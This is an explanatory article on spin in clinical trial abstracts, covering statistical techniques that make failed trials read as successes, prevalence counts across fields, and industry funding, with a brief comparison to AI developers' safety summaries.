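# Spin and favorable framing in summaries of clinical trials and AI risk assessments

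## What counts as spin in a summary of trial results?

In medical research, spin is reporting that makes a study's results look more favorable than the data support, whatever the author's motive. Authors produce it by choosing which results to mention, how to describe them and how far to carry the conclusion, and seldom by giving a false number. A reader who has only the summary usually cannot tell. The word came into science from politics and public relations. Yavchitz (2016) traces its first use in medicine to Richard Horton, who wrote in 1995 of "the conscious and unconscious tricks of authorial rhetoric". Horton mostly meant persuasive language, but later researchers widened the idea to include the selection and interpretation of results, and began to count how often spin occurs. Companies that build AI systems now publish summaries of their own safety tests, which can be slanted in the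 same way.

### How a trial reaches its result

In a randomised trial, investigators assign patients by chance to a treatment or to a comparison, such as a placebo, so that the groups are alike on average in everything except the treatment. If the investigators run the trial properly, only the treatment or chance can explain a later difference between the groups. Most of the statistics in a trial report are there to assess how easily chance alone could have produced that difference.

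Before a trial starts, investigators name one of the outcomes they will measure as the primary endpoint, on which they will judge the treatment. The other outcomes are secondary endpoints. Investigators commit to one outcome in advance because a drug that does nothing still has about a 5% chance of passing the usual statistical test on any single outcome by luck, and about a 40% chance of passing on at least one of ten independent outcomes. A good result on a secondary endpoint may justify another trial, but it cannot make up for a failed primary endpoint.

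In an invented trial of a heart failure drug, 200 patients take the drug and 200 take a placebo. The primary endpoint is hospital admission within a year. In the drug group, 28 patients (14%) are admitted, compared with 42 (21%) in the placebo group, a difference of 7 percentage points in the drug's favor.

The p-value for that difference is about 0.06. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines a p-value as the probability of data at least as far from the test's prediction as the data observed, if every assumption behind the test were correct. Usually one of those assumptions is that the treatment has no effect. So if the drug were useless and the trial were run a hundred times, about six of the runs would show a gap of 7 points or more in either direction. People often misread this as a 6% probability that the drug is useless.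 By convention, a result is statistically significant when p is 0.05 or lower, so the invented trial's result is nonsignificant. By the test's preset standard, chance could plausibly produce such a result, but the drug may still have an effect.

The 95% confidence interval is more informative. It gives the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, here from 14.4 points fewer admissions to 0.4 points more. (Over many valid studies, 95% of intervals built this way contain the true effect.) This range includes a very slight harm and no effect, but also a benefit twice the size of the one observed.

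An interval that wide is a sign of low power. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. Suppose the drug truly lowers admissions from 21% to 14%. A trial with 200 patients in each group would reach significance a little less than half the time, and the investigators would need about 460 in each group for an 80% chance.

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and an injection procedure called sclerotherapy. The sample-size calculation suggested 1,800 patients, but the investigators studied only 100, which gave them a 5% chance of a significant result even if the difference they considered worthwhile existed. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval allowed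 for differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. To show that one treatment is no worse than another, investigators have to set a non-inferiority margin in advance, which is the largest worsening that would still be acceptable, and then show that the confidence interval excludes anything larger.

### One result, two conclusions

A fair conclusion for the heart failure trial might read:

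> Fewer patients went into hospital on the drug than on placebo (14% against 21%), but the difference of 7 percentage points was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval 14.4 points fewer to 0.4 points more; p = 0.06). The trial does not establish that the drug prevents admissions, but a worthwhile benefit is still possible, and a larger trial could settle the question.

Another author, with the same data, might write:

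> The drug cut hospital admissions by one third, with a strong trend toward significance. It offers an effective new option for patients with heart disease.

The only figure in the second version is correct, since 14 is a third less than 21. But that version omits how common admission was to begin with and that the data are compatible with no effect. CONSORT (2025), the standard checklist for reports of randomised trials, requires both the absolute and the relative effect for yes-or-no outcomes like admission, along with a measure of precision such as the confidence interval.

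A reader could fairly object that calling the trial a failure makes too much of a convention, since p-values of 0.06 and 0.05 represent nearly the same evidence. Greenland and colleagues think that sorting results into significant and nonsignificant often does damage, and they would emphasize the size of the effect and its uncertainty instead. The second version's main fault is that it omits this uncertainty, which would mislead readers under any threshold. Intervals also seem to help readers in practice. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found that people who see results with intervals are less likely to declare flatly that an effect is present or absent, though many still overstate how certain the interval is.

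### The 2010 definition and the question of motive

The most cited definition of spin comes from *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron, Dutton and colleagues, 2010). It covers "specific reporting strategies, whatever their motive" that present the tested treatment as beneficial when the primary endpoint shows no significant difference, or that draw the reader's attention away from nonsignificant results. Boutron and colleagues examined 72 trials that had missed their primary endpoint and found spin in more than half of the abstracts' conclusions.

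The words "whatever their motive" make the definition usable, because hardly anyone has evidence of intent. Boutron and Ravaud (2018), in *Misrepresentation and distortion of research in biomedical literature*, consider it almost impossible to find out why a given passage is slanted. The author may have misunderstood the statistics, copied the phrasing of earlier papers, been unconsciously enthusiastic, or set out to mislead. Under a definition that ignores motive, two trained readers can check whether the results support the conclusion, though this still takes judgment. When Haneef, Lazarus and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretation of Results of Studies Evaluating an Intervention*, had two researchers rate health news for spin, their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

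Calling a passage spin therefore does not imply that its writer was dishonest. In *A Brief Overview of Spin*, van Hoesel prefers to speak of spin "practices" because "strategies" suggests a plan. But Boutron and Ravaud observe that spin often favors the author's financial, intellectual or academic interests. The evidence on particular interests is thinner. Van Hoesel cites two studies that found no significant relation between spin and industry funding or non-financial conflicts of interest, though these results do not show that there is none.

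The 2010 definition covers only trials with a nonsignificant primary endpoint. Boutron and Ravaud later extended the term to any reporting that fails to reflect the findings faithfully and could affect the reader's impression of them. This broader definition also covers overselling a modest success or ignoring side effects. It is harder to apply because people disagree about what is faithful, and some researchers defend a degree of rhetoric as essential to communicating science. A workable test is whether someone who read only the summary would believe roughly what the data support, and emphasis that passes this test is not spin.

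### Three families of spin

Researchers commonly sort spin into misleading reporting, misleading interpretation and unjustified extrapolation. *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* (Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues, 2015) develops a version of this grouping for studies without random assignment, and *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) uses the same grouping for randomised trials.

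Misleading reporting means describing the results incompletely or too favorably. In one abstract that Lazarus and colleagues examined, on internet-delivered therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder, the authors reported improvements in symptoms and general functioning but left out that quality of life had not improved. Loaded wording, such as "excellent" results or "a trend toward significance", is also misleading reporting. The second conclusion of the heart failure trial has both faults, because it omits the interval and calls a nonsignificant result "a strong trend".

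Misleading interpretation means drawing a conclusion that does not follow from the results, even if all the figures are reported. Lazarus and colleagues cite a study of 66 patients in which the authors claimed that more patients survived to reach hospital with machine chest compressions than with manual ones. The odds ratio was 1.69, where 1 means no difference, and its interval ran from 0.79 to 3.63. Authors can also make the opposite mistake. In a study of 352 patients with replacement heart valves, 69.3% of those with mechanical valves were alive after 20 years, against 56.6% of those with biological ones, but the authors called mortality "statistically similar" because the comparison was not significant. In both studies, the authors drew a firm conclusion from an interval too wide to support one. The claim in the heart failure summary that the drug is "effective" is an example of the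 first mistake.

Unjustified extrapolation applies a finding to patients, treatments or outcomes that the study did not cover, or turns it into advice that the study cannot support. One paper suggested that a program aimed at colorectal cancer might also affect the course of other cancers and chronic diseases. Surgeons who had followed 109 patients wrote that one should not hesitate to perform their operation in difficult cases. The invented summary makes a similar but smaller leap from a trial in heart failure to an option for "patients with heart disease".

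These headings are one way to classify spin. Boutron and Ravaud acknowledge that several arrangements are possible, and theirs has a separate heading for misreported methods, such as when authors describe a trial as "double-blind" although the blinding was not credible.

### Fabrication, non-publication and outcome switching

Unlike fabrication, which invents or alters data, spin leaves the data intact, so a careful reader with the full results can usually correct for it. Boutron and Ravaud point out that there are formal procedures against fabrication, which they think is probably very rare, while many scientists regard distorted reporting as acceptable.

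Non-publication is a separate problem from spin, because an unpublished trial has no text to slant, but both can affect the same body of research. Boutron and Ravaud describe a comparison of published antidepressant trials with the US drug regulator's reviews of the underlying data. It showed that nonsignificant studies were missing from the journals and that some published studies had conclusions slanted toward benefit.

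Outcome switching is harder to separate from spin. Authors switch outcomes when they replace or reorder the endpoints after the trial has begun, typically so that a favorable result replaces the primary endpoint. Boutron and Ravaud count this as a form of spin, as do Ajdovec and colleagues. The change can be small. In one example from Ajdovec and colleagues' data, the primary outcome was "pain severity and knee range of motion" and the reported outcome was "pain". Readers have to detect switching differently from other spin. An abstract may match the paper perfectly when both use the wrong endpoint, so the reader has to check the protocol or the trial registry. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) requires authors to give the registration number and say where the protocol is available.

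### Why the summary matters so much

Spin in summaries matters more because many people don't read the whole paper. Van Hoesel cites a survey in which 98.6% of health academics and researchers read the abstract first, and notes that clinicians rely heavily on abstracts because they lack time or because the article is behind a paywall. People outside medicine may instead learn about a trial from a press release, the news, or a lay summary, which is an account of the results written for the public in plain language. Of the 130 health news items that Haneef and colleagues studied, 78% gave neither a full reference nor a link to the scientific article. Experiments on whether spin changes what readers conclude have had mixed results, but a reader who cannot get to the paper cannot correct a slanted account of it.

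AI developers' summaries raise the same question. When a company releases a new model, it often issues a system card (also called a model card or model report), which describes the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Some of the tests measure uplift, meaning how much better people perform a harmful or dual-use task with the model than with other resources such as the internet. An uplift study resembles a clinical trial in that it compares people who have a model with people who do not. Other tests give the model tasks directly, and their results depend on elicitation, the testers' efforts to get the model's best performance. The developer then judges whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which it has said it will add safeguards or withhold the model. The company writing the summary therefore has a commercial interest in a reassuring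 answer, much as a drug company does, and outside readers may have little other evidence. A drug company usually hopes its trial will show a difference between the groups, whereas an AI developer hopes an uplift study will show none, and a study with too few participants is quite likely to miss a real difference.

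## How can a failed trial be made to read as a success?

In the invented heart failure trial, 14% of patients on the drug were hospitalized, against 21% on placebo, but the p-value was 0.06, so the drug missed its primary endpoint. An author can still make the same data read as a success. Pannuti, da Silva and colleagues (2025) list most of the usual techniques in *Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board*, an editorial for a journal of dental implant research.

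### Leading with a secondary endpoint

Suppose the investigators also measured ten secondary outcomes, and one of them, breathlessness, gave a p-value of 0.03. The abstract could then open like this:

> The drug significantly reduced breathlessness in patients with heart failure (p = 0.03).

A reader will treat that 0.03 as the result of a single test chosen in advance, but the author had ten results to pick from. If the drug does nothing, each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding no effect. With ten independent outcomes, the chance that all ten tests do so is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one passes by luck. With two endpoints, where success on either would count, the chance is about 10%, according to guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

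Outcomes measured in the same patients are rarely independent, since someone who stays out of hospital is probably also less breathless. That brings the chance of at least one false positive below 40%, though it stays above 5% unless the outcomes are effectively duplicates. The simplest way to correct for the number of tests, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 standard by that number. Each of ten outcomes would then need a p-value of 0.005 or lower, and the breathlessness result would no longer be significant. Pannuti and colleagues note that critics find this correction too strict because it hides real effects. But a reader can't apply any correction without knowing how many outcomes the investigators tested.

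The technique works especially well in fields where trials measure several related outcomes. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in myeloma, a blood cancer, whose primary endpoint was progression-free survival, the time patients lived without their disease progressing. A redesign partway through prevented a proper assessment of that endpoint. The trial's abstract led with the share of patients who responded to treatment, 51.7%, and called the regimen "encouraging", although progression-free survival was only 4.4 months.

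Breathlessness may matter more to patients than admissions do, but that is a reason to make it the primary endpoint of the next trial rather than to present this one as a success.

### Subgroups and changed populations

The investigators can also keep the primary endpoint but report it only for a subgroup of patients. Suppose 220 of the 400 patients are under 65, split evenly between drug and placebo. Among them, 10 of 110 on the drug were admitted to hospital, against 22 of 110 on placebo, which gives a p-value of 0.02. The investigators write in the abstract that "the drug halved admissions in patients under 65" and leave out the older patients, of whom 18 of 90 were admitted on the drug and 20 of 90 on placebo.

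The sentence implies that the drug works specifically in younger patients. To support that, the author would have to compare the two effects (10.9 and 2.2 percentage points) directly, and the difference between them has a p-value of about 0.26. The data are quite compatible with the drug having the same modest effect at every age, or no effect at all.

A significant subgroup result is easy to produce when the overall result narrowly misses significance. If investigators randomly split the patients in a trial with an overall p-value of 0.06 into two equal halves, one half would show a significant benefit more than a third of the time. With five unrelated splits, the chance that at least one produces such a half is almost nine in ten. Pannuti and colleagues therefore advise against any subgroup analysis not specified in the protocol. Even a specified analysis needs a direct test of whether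 the benefit differs between the groups.

Some authors also highlight subgroup results that aren't statistically significant. In one of the myeloma trials that Singstock and colleagues reviewed, the authors described an exploratory subgroup result with a p-value of 0.1 as a "trend to higher response".

A less visible change is to drop patients who did not follow the treatment. An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone in the group to which chance assigned them, and a per-protocol analysis counts only those who took the treatment as planned. Suppose that 20 patients in each group stopped taking their capsules, and that 8 of those on the drug and 5 of those on placebo later went into hospital. Without them, the rates are 20 of 180 (11.1%) and 37 of 180 (20.6%), with a p-value of 0.01:

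> Among patients who took the drug as directed, admissions fell by nearly half (p = 0.01).

One common reason patients stop taking a drug is that they are getting worse, so a per-protocol analysis that excludes them leaves out some of the drug's failures. The remaining patients are also no longer the groups that randomisation created, so the comparison loses the protection against bias that randomisation gave it. A per-protocol result can add useful information to the result for all randomised patients, but it cannot replace it.

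### Before-and-after change in the treated group

The investigators also measured how far patients could walk in six minutes, at the start and after a year. Patients on the drug gained 12 metres on average (p = 0.01) and patients on placebo gained 8 metres (p = 0.09).

> Walking distance improved significantly with the drug but not with placebo.

Each half of that sentence is correct, but the difference between the groups is 4 metres, with a p-value of about 0.54. The trial had a placebo group because patients often improve without an effective drug. Many enter a trial during a bad spell and then drift back towards their usual state, which statisticians call regression to the mean. In a before-and-after test, all of that improvement looks like an effect of the treatment.

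Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, calculated how often testing each group separately against its baseline suggests a difference between two identical treatments. If each test has a probability *P* of finding a significant change, the chance that one group shows a significant change and the other does not is 2*P*(1 − *P*). When nobody improves, *P* is 0.05 and the chance is 9.5%. The chance peaks at 50% when *P* is one half, as in a trial of moderate size where both groups improve somewhat. Half of these false differences would favor the drug, so at the peak the chance of a false result in its favor is 25%, ten times the 2.5% that a proper two-sided test allows.

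They checked the algebra by simulating 10,000 trials with 30 patients in each group and the same average improvement in both. In 37.1% of the trials, one group showed a significant change and the other did not. A direct comparison of the groups gave a false positive in 4.6%, close to the intended 5%.

They started with a real product, an "anti-ageing" cream widely publicised as the first proven to work in a randomised trial. Wrinkles improved significantly with the cream (p = 0.013) but not with the same base without the active product (p = 0.11). The news media reported improvements of 43% and 22% respectively, but the trial's investigators acknowledged in their discussion that the difference between those figures was not significant. Separate confidence intervals for each group lead to the same mistake, because a reader needs the interval for the difference between the groups.

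Some authors base a claim of benefit on before-and-after changes even after testing the difference between groups. *Problems in the reporting of acne clinical trials* cites an abstract that claimed an advantage for a computer presentation over a written handout, although the comparison between groups in the main text was nonsignificant.

### The "trend toward significance"

The shortest technique is to reword the result, as in "The drug showed a strong trend toward significance (p = 0.06)." Taken literally, this means that the result was moving toward significance. *Common misinterpretations of statistical significance and P-values in dairy research* points out that a trend requires several results pointing the same way, so a single p-value cannot show one. By the same logic, researchers should describe a p-value of 0.04 as a trend toward nonsignificance, but they don't.

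Authors who report a "trend toward significance" usually seem to mean that the trial would have succeeded with more patients. Wood, Freemantle and colleagues (2014) tested that prediction mathematically in *Trap of trends to statistical significance*. They took a finished trial with a given p-value, used its estimated effect and the uncertainty of that estimate to describe what the true effect might be, and calculated what would happen if investigators added more patients. The result depends only on the original p-value and the number of patients added relative to the size of the original trial.

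If a trial with a p-value of 0.08 added 10% more patients, its p-value would rise 39% of the time. With 20% more patients, it would rise about 35% of the time and stay above 0.05 more than half the time. Even if the trial doubled in size, the p-value would rise 23% of the time. A p-value of exactly 0.05, which most authors would report as a success, would rise 21% of the time if the trial doubled, so results just above and just below the threshold are about equally likely to weaken with more data.

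These figures partly support the defenders of "trend", because the p-value is always more likely to fall than to rise as data are added. By the same method, doubling the size of the invented trial would make its result significant about three times in four. That is a fair reason to run a larger trial, but calling the trend "strong" obscures a substantial chance, one in four, that the larger trial would fail too. The calculation also favors the drug, because Wood and colleagues treat all possible effect sizes as equally likely beforehand. If most new drugs in a field have small effects or none, the true chance of reaching significance is lower.

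Trial reports can describe a result that missed statistical significance as almost significant. In *Analysis of 567,758 randomized controlled trials published over 30 years reveals trends*, Otte, Vinkers and colleagues (2022) searched the full text of those trials for 505 such phrases. They found at least one in 8.65% of the trials, a share that stayed stable from 1990 to 2020. "Marginally significant" was the most common, in 7,735 trials, and "a strong trend" appeared in 1,700. They also extracted 11,926 of the p-values that followed these phrases and found a median of 0.06.

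The 8.65% figure measures how often certain phrases appear, and those phrases are not always spin. One of them, "failed to reach statistical significance", plainly states a fact. Otte and colleagues could not tell whether a phrase described a primary endpoint or a minor one, and they may have missed other phrases with the same meaning. Over time, "a numerical trend" became about ten times as common, while "not quite significant" declined. *The trends for the "trend toward significance" in the pediatric literature* reports that inappropriate use of "trend" in children's medicine fell significantly between 2010–2011 and 2020–2021.

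### Nonsignificance read as equivalence

An author can also turn a nonsignificant result to advantage when the comparison is with an established treatment. Suppose that the comparison group had taken an older drug in place of placebo, and that the new drug had done worse, with 42 of 200 patients going into hospital against 28 of 200. The p-value is still 0.06:

> The new drug was as effective as standard treatment, with no significant difference in admissions.

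The interval now runs from 0.4 fewer admissions per 100 patients on the new drug to 14.4 more. The new drug might put another 14 patients in every 100 into hospital, so the trial has not shown that the drug matches the old one. Smaller trials make it easier to claim that the two drugs match. With half as many patients and the same percentages, the p-value would be about 0.19, and "no significant difference" would sound more convincing although the investigators knew less. To claim that the new drug is no worse, an author needs a trial with a non-inferiority margin.

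Altman and Bland cite a review of 71 trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* with p-values above 0.1. Only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments. Mistaking a non-significant result for evidence of no effect can also lead people to overlook a good treatment. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, mostly streptokinase, only five were significant on their own, but all 24 together showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Altman and Bland attribute a long delay in recognising streptokinase's value to the lack of significance in the individual trials.

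Authors sometimes interpret one nonsignificant result as favoring a treatment and also as showing that the treatments are comparable. Singstock and colleagues describe a myeloma trial whose authors wrote of a "trend favoring" one regimen and also suggested that the regimens were comparable, although they had not designed the trial to show comparability.

### Relative effects without absolute ones

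A reader who sees only "the drug cut hospital admissions by one third" can't work out how much a patient stands to gain. In the invented trial, there were 7 fewer admissions per 100 patients on the drug, so if that estimate is right, doctors would have to treat about 14 patients for a year to prevent one admission. If only 3 in 1,000 patients were admitted on placebo and 2 in 1,000 on the drug, the reduction would still be one third, but doctors would have to treat 1,000 patients to prevent one admission.

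The choice of relative measure can make the effect look even larger. The odds of admission (patients admitted divided by patients not admitted) were 28 to 172 on the drug and 42 to 158 on placebo, a reduction of 39%. Most readers will take "39% lower odds" to mean 39% fewer admissions.

A relative effect is useful because doctors can apply it to patients whose starting risk differs from the trial's, provided the proportional effect is similar. But like any other estimate, it should be reported with a confidence interval. For the invented trial, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 57% reduction to a 3% increase.

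### When a favorable account is fair

The objection that 0.05 is only a convention applies to all these techniques, and many statisticians want to change the cutoff or drop it. Aguinis, Vassar and Wayant (2021) describe the debate over lowering it to 0.005 and over a proposal, with more than 800 signatories, to abandon statistical significance altogether. Pannuti and colleagues tell authors to report the p-value, such as "p = 0.06", rather than writing only "not statistically significant". Otte and colleagues, who counted the "trend" phrases, partly blame the fixed cutoff. Even Wood and colleagues accept that some near misses are "interesting hints".

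There is also evidence that authors who favor a treatment after a nonsignificant result often have some support in their data. *Are potentially clinically meaningful benefits misinterpreted in cardiovascular randomized trials?* covers 18 such trials whose authors concluded that the treatment was superior. In 12 of them, both the estimate and the favorable end of the confidence interval reached a potentially meaningful benefit, and in 2, neither did. But the study's standards were lenient. The estimate needed to be only a 6% reduction in relative risk, and the favorable end of the interval had to reach a 25% reduction, which is easier in a small trial because its interval is wide.

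So an author may fairly report a near miss with its estimate and interval, and call for a larger trial. Two checks separate this from spin. The first is whether the author states the primary result, on admissions, before anything else, including the results for breathlessness or the under-65s. The second is whether the author would treat an unwelcome near miss the same way. Suppose the figures had been reversed, with 42 admissions on the drug and 28 on placebo. An author who would then have written "no significant difference" rather than "a strong trend toward harm" is applying the significance threshold only when it favors the drug.

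A reader can't see that imaginary abstract, but the paper may contain a real equivalent, such as a side effect with a p-value of 0.06 that the authors dismiss as nonsignificant. A reader can also check the analysis plan. Pannuti and colleagues want investigators to write down, before they collect any data, their significance threshold and which patients they will analyse. At that point, investigators don't yet know which choice will favor the drug.

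## How often do trial abstracts contain spin?

About half or slightly more of published trials that miss their primary endpoint have some spin in the abstract. Researchers have found roughly that share in several fields of medicine since 2010. Other published rates are much lower or higher, mostly because the researchers rated different kinds of trials or counted different things as spin.

### How researchers make a count

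In *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, Khan, Lateef and colleagues (2019) followed the usual procedure. They searched six leading journals for cardiovascular trials published from 2015 to 2017 and found 2,473 reports. They excluded pilot studies, non-inferiority trials, trials with several treatment groups and other designs that would have complicated the ratings, which left 229 trials with a clearly stated primary endpoint. Their sample was the 93 trials with a nonsignificant result on that endpoint.

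Two of the researchers then read every report independently. They checked the title and each section of the abstract and main text for techniques on a fixed list, such as stressing a significant subgroup or presenting a nonsignificant difference as equivalence. They settled disagreements by discussion, and a third researcher decided any that remained.

Because these ratings take judgment, many researchers also publish a measure of how well the raters agreed. The usual one, kappa, discounts the agreement that guessing would produce:

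kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each find spin in half of the abstracts, they will agree on half by chance, so a kappa of 0.7 means they agreed on 85%. The two cardiology raters had kappas between 0.64 and 0.79, depending on the section.

### Trials that missed their primary endpoint

*Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* is the source of the 2010 definition and of the method many later researchers used. Boutron and colleagues screened 616 reports of randomised trials published in December 2006 and found 72 with a suitable design, a clearly identified primary endpoint and a nonsignificant result on that endpoint. They found spin in 13 of the 72 titles (18.0%; 95% confidence interval 10.0% to 28.9%), 27 of the abstracts' results sections (37.5%; 26.4% to 49.7%) and 42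 of the abstracts' conclusions (58.3%; 46.1% to 69.8%). Of those 42 conclusions, 17 were only about how effective the treatment was.

Spin was slightly less common in the main texts, appearing in 29.2% of the results sections, 43.1% of the discussions and 50.0% of the conclusions. The abstract's conclusion, which many readers rely on, was therefore the part of the article that most often contained spin.

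*'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 35 studies of spin. Five of them measured how often spin appeared in the abstracts of trials that aimed to show one treatment was better but missed their primary endpoint. The median was 60.5%, with a range of 40.0% to 68.1%. Two studies that included similar trials regardless of whether they met their primary endpoint found rates of only about 10% and 23%.

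Later counts of failed trials gave similar results. Khan and colleagues found spin in 53 of 93 cardiology abstracts (57%). In *Evaluation of spin in abstracts of papers in psychiatry and psychology journals*, Jellison, Roberts and colleagues found it in 65 of 116 (56%). Both groups found spin in just under half of the abstracts' conclusions, but it appeared in 11% of the cardiology titles and only 2% of the psychiatric ones. Spin seems somewhat less common in obstetrics and gynecology. *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* reports it in 33% of abstracts of failed trials in five leading journals.

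The 57% rate includes both flagrant and mild cases. Khan and colleagues rated spin in a conclusion as high if the authors did not acknowledge the failed endpoint, expressed no uncertainty and did not call for further trials. Only 5 of the 93 cardiology abstracts had high spin. Another 30 had low spin, meaning the authors either acknowledged the failed endpoint or expressed uncertainty and called for further trials. In the earlier studies that Chiu and colleagues combined, 141 of 474 abstracts (30%) had high spin, under a slightly broader definition. The cardiology sample came only from prominent journals, which may explain part of the difference.

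### Why recent rates run from 35% to 97%

Three recent counts of spin range from 35% to 97% of trials, and each covers a different field. Singstock and colleagues found spin in 35% of myeloma trials. Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025), in *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*, found it in 53% of trials in allergy and immunology. Tier, Verveer and colleagues (2026), in *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin*, found it in 97% of trials of robotic devices used in rehabilitation, mostly for patients with neurological conditions.

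| Count | Field | Trials in the sample | With spin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Cardiology | 93, all failed | 57% |
| Jellison and colleagues | Psychiatry and psychology | 116, all failed | 56% |
| Hamdan and colleagues | Allergy and immunology | 66, all failed | 53% (35 trials) |
| Singstock and colleagues | Myeloma | 71, of which 22 failed | 35% (25 trials) |
| Tier and colleagues | Robotic physiotherapy | 160, failed or not | 97% |

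The myeloma rate is low because most of the trials met their primary endpoint. Singstock and colleagues found spin in 14 of the 22 trials that missed it (64%), but in only 9 of the 46 that met it (20%). The other two cases were among the three trials whose primary endpoint could not be properly assessed. With only 22 failed trials, the 64% has a confidence interval of roughly 43% to 80%, which is compatible with the rates for cardiology, psychiatry and allergy.

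The rate of spin in the myeloma trials also depends heavily on how spin is defined. In 63 of the 71 trials, the conclusion agreed with the result on the primary endpoint. If Singstock and colleagues had counted only the conclusions that did not agree, their rate would have been 11% instead of 35%. The lowest rate in the 2017 review, 9.7% for lung cancer trials, was based on this kind of narrower definition.

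The robotics rate has several causes. Tier and colleagues did not limit their sample to failed trials, which would normally lower the rate, but they used a strict seven-item checklist. One item was failure to mention adverse events, a fault found in 90% of the abstracts. This omission is serious, but it differs from presenting a failed trial as a success. It explains only part of the gap. About 130 of the 160 abstracts had two or more kinds of spin, so at least 81% would still have counted as having spin without that item.

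No primary endpoint was stated in 28% of the trials. Tier and colleagues treated every outcome in those trials as primary, sometimes more than 20, and few abstracts have room to report that many. They acknowledge that they were "perhaps overly stringent". Yet many of the researchers who ran the trials had plainly overstated their results, claiming that the robots worked because patients improved from their own starting point, although the difference between the groups was nonsignificant.

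The robotics raters also agreed less often than the cardiology raters. For overenthusiastic interpretation of nonsignificant results, the item closest to the 2010 definition, kappa was only 0.35, and the two raters disagreed on more than a quarter of the trials. For omission of results that favored the control treatment, kappa was 0.10 even though the raters agreed on 92.5% of the trials. Only six trials had any such result, so raters who nearly always answered no would have agreed about 92% of the time by chance. Raters resolve these disagreements before they publish a total, so a reader who sees only "97%" cannot tell how many ratings were contested.

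*Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials* reports another high rate, with spin in 130 of 147 trials (88.4%) of hip and knee replacement. Pilot and feasibility trials mainly test whether a larger trial is practical, and the raters counted it as spin when authors stressed a treatment's benefits instead. They found this in 120 trials. Only 40 of the 147 (27.2%) presented nonsignificant or unfeasible results as effective or feasible, which is closer to what other researchers count as spin.

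### What the rates are rates of

The figure of about one half applies only to published trials with a nonsignificant primary endpoint. Boutron and colleagues found spin in 42 conclusions, which was 58% of the trials in that group but only 7% of the 616 reports they screened. The rate for all 616 is unknown because they did not rate the 544 reports outside that group, some of which may have oversold a modest success or played down side effects. None of these counts include unpublished trials.

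Rates for parts of an abstract can have yet another denominator, the number of abstracts with any spin. Hamdan and colleagues report spin in the conclusions of 85.7% of these abstracts, or 30 of 35. Those 30 make up 45% of the abstracts for all 66 failed trials, close to the figures for cardiology and psychiatry.

The samples are also small enough for one journal to affect the total. In the allergy count, 10 of the 12 trials from *Frontiers in Immunology* had spin, compared with just under half of those from the two other journals that supplied most of the sample. Without those 12 trials, the overall rate would fall from 53% to 46%. The confidence interval for the full sample runs from about 41% to 65%, so these counts don't establish that allergy researchers are more careful than cardiologists.

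### Does industry funding predict spin?

Drug companies have an interest in favorable abstracts. Chiu and colleagues describe an internal company email with the subject line "spinning Serpell", a reference to a study's lead investigator. The writer asked how to make an unfavorable comparison "sound better than it looks on the graphs".

That email is evidence of intent in one case, but it does not show that spin is more common in industry trials. To test that, Chiu and colleagues combined seven studies covering 1,110 publications. Spin was 1.08 times as common in industry-funded work, with a confidence interval of 0.87 to 1.34, so the data are compatible with anything from 13% less spin to 34% more, including no difference.

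Later studies have not found a significant association between industry funding and spin either, though most are too small to settle the question. Jellison and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 1.0, but they had only 12 industry-funded trials, and their interval ran from 0.3 to 3.2. Hamdan and colleagues found spin in 13 of 27 industry-sponsored trials (48%) and 22 of 39 others (56%). Khan and colleagues found no significant association in cardiology, and Tier and colleagues found none in robotics.

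Raters' expectations are unlikely to have hidden a large association between industry funding and spin. Only two of the 34 studies of published articles in the 2017 review concealed the authors, funder or journal from the raters. Raters who were suspicious of industry trials could have judged them more harshly, which would have made an association easier to find.

In myeloma, by contrast, spin was more common in trials with only nonprofit funding, appearing in 8 of 12 (67%), compared with 14 of 54 (26%) with industry or mixed funding. Singstock and colleagues suspect that nonprofit trials are more often too small and therefore fail more often. Only 42% of the nonprofit trials met their primary endpoint, compared with 81% of those with only industry funding. The higher failure rate probably explains only part of the gap in spin. If spin depended only on whether a trial failed, the spin rates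 in failed and successful myeloma trials would predict spin in about 45% of the nonprofit trials and 32% of the others. The association with funding was no longer significant after Singstock and colleagues adjusted for failure and other factors, but with 12 nonprofit trials they could not have measured it precisely.

Hamdan and colleagues cite three earlier studies that found more spin in industry-funded trials and three that did not. Khan and colleagues add that researchers often fail to disclose financial ties, which would make a real association harder to detect. Even so, a missed primary endpoint is a better predictor of spin than the trial's funding source. Missing the primary endpoint was the only factor that Chiu and colleagues found linked to more spin in several studies. In the myeloma trials, the odds of spin were about 85% lower when the trial met its primary endpoint, although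 the interval was wide, from 30% to 97% lower.

### Counting spin with language models

Two people can read only a limited number of reports, and most of these counts cover fewer than 200 trials. Several researchers have therefore tested whether language models could do some of the reading.

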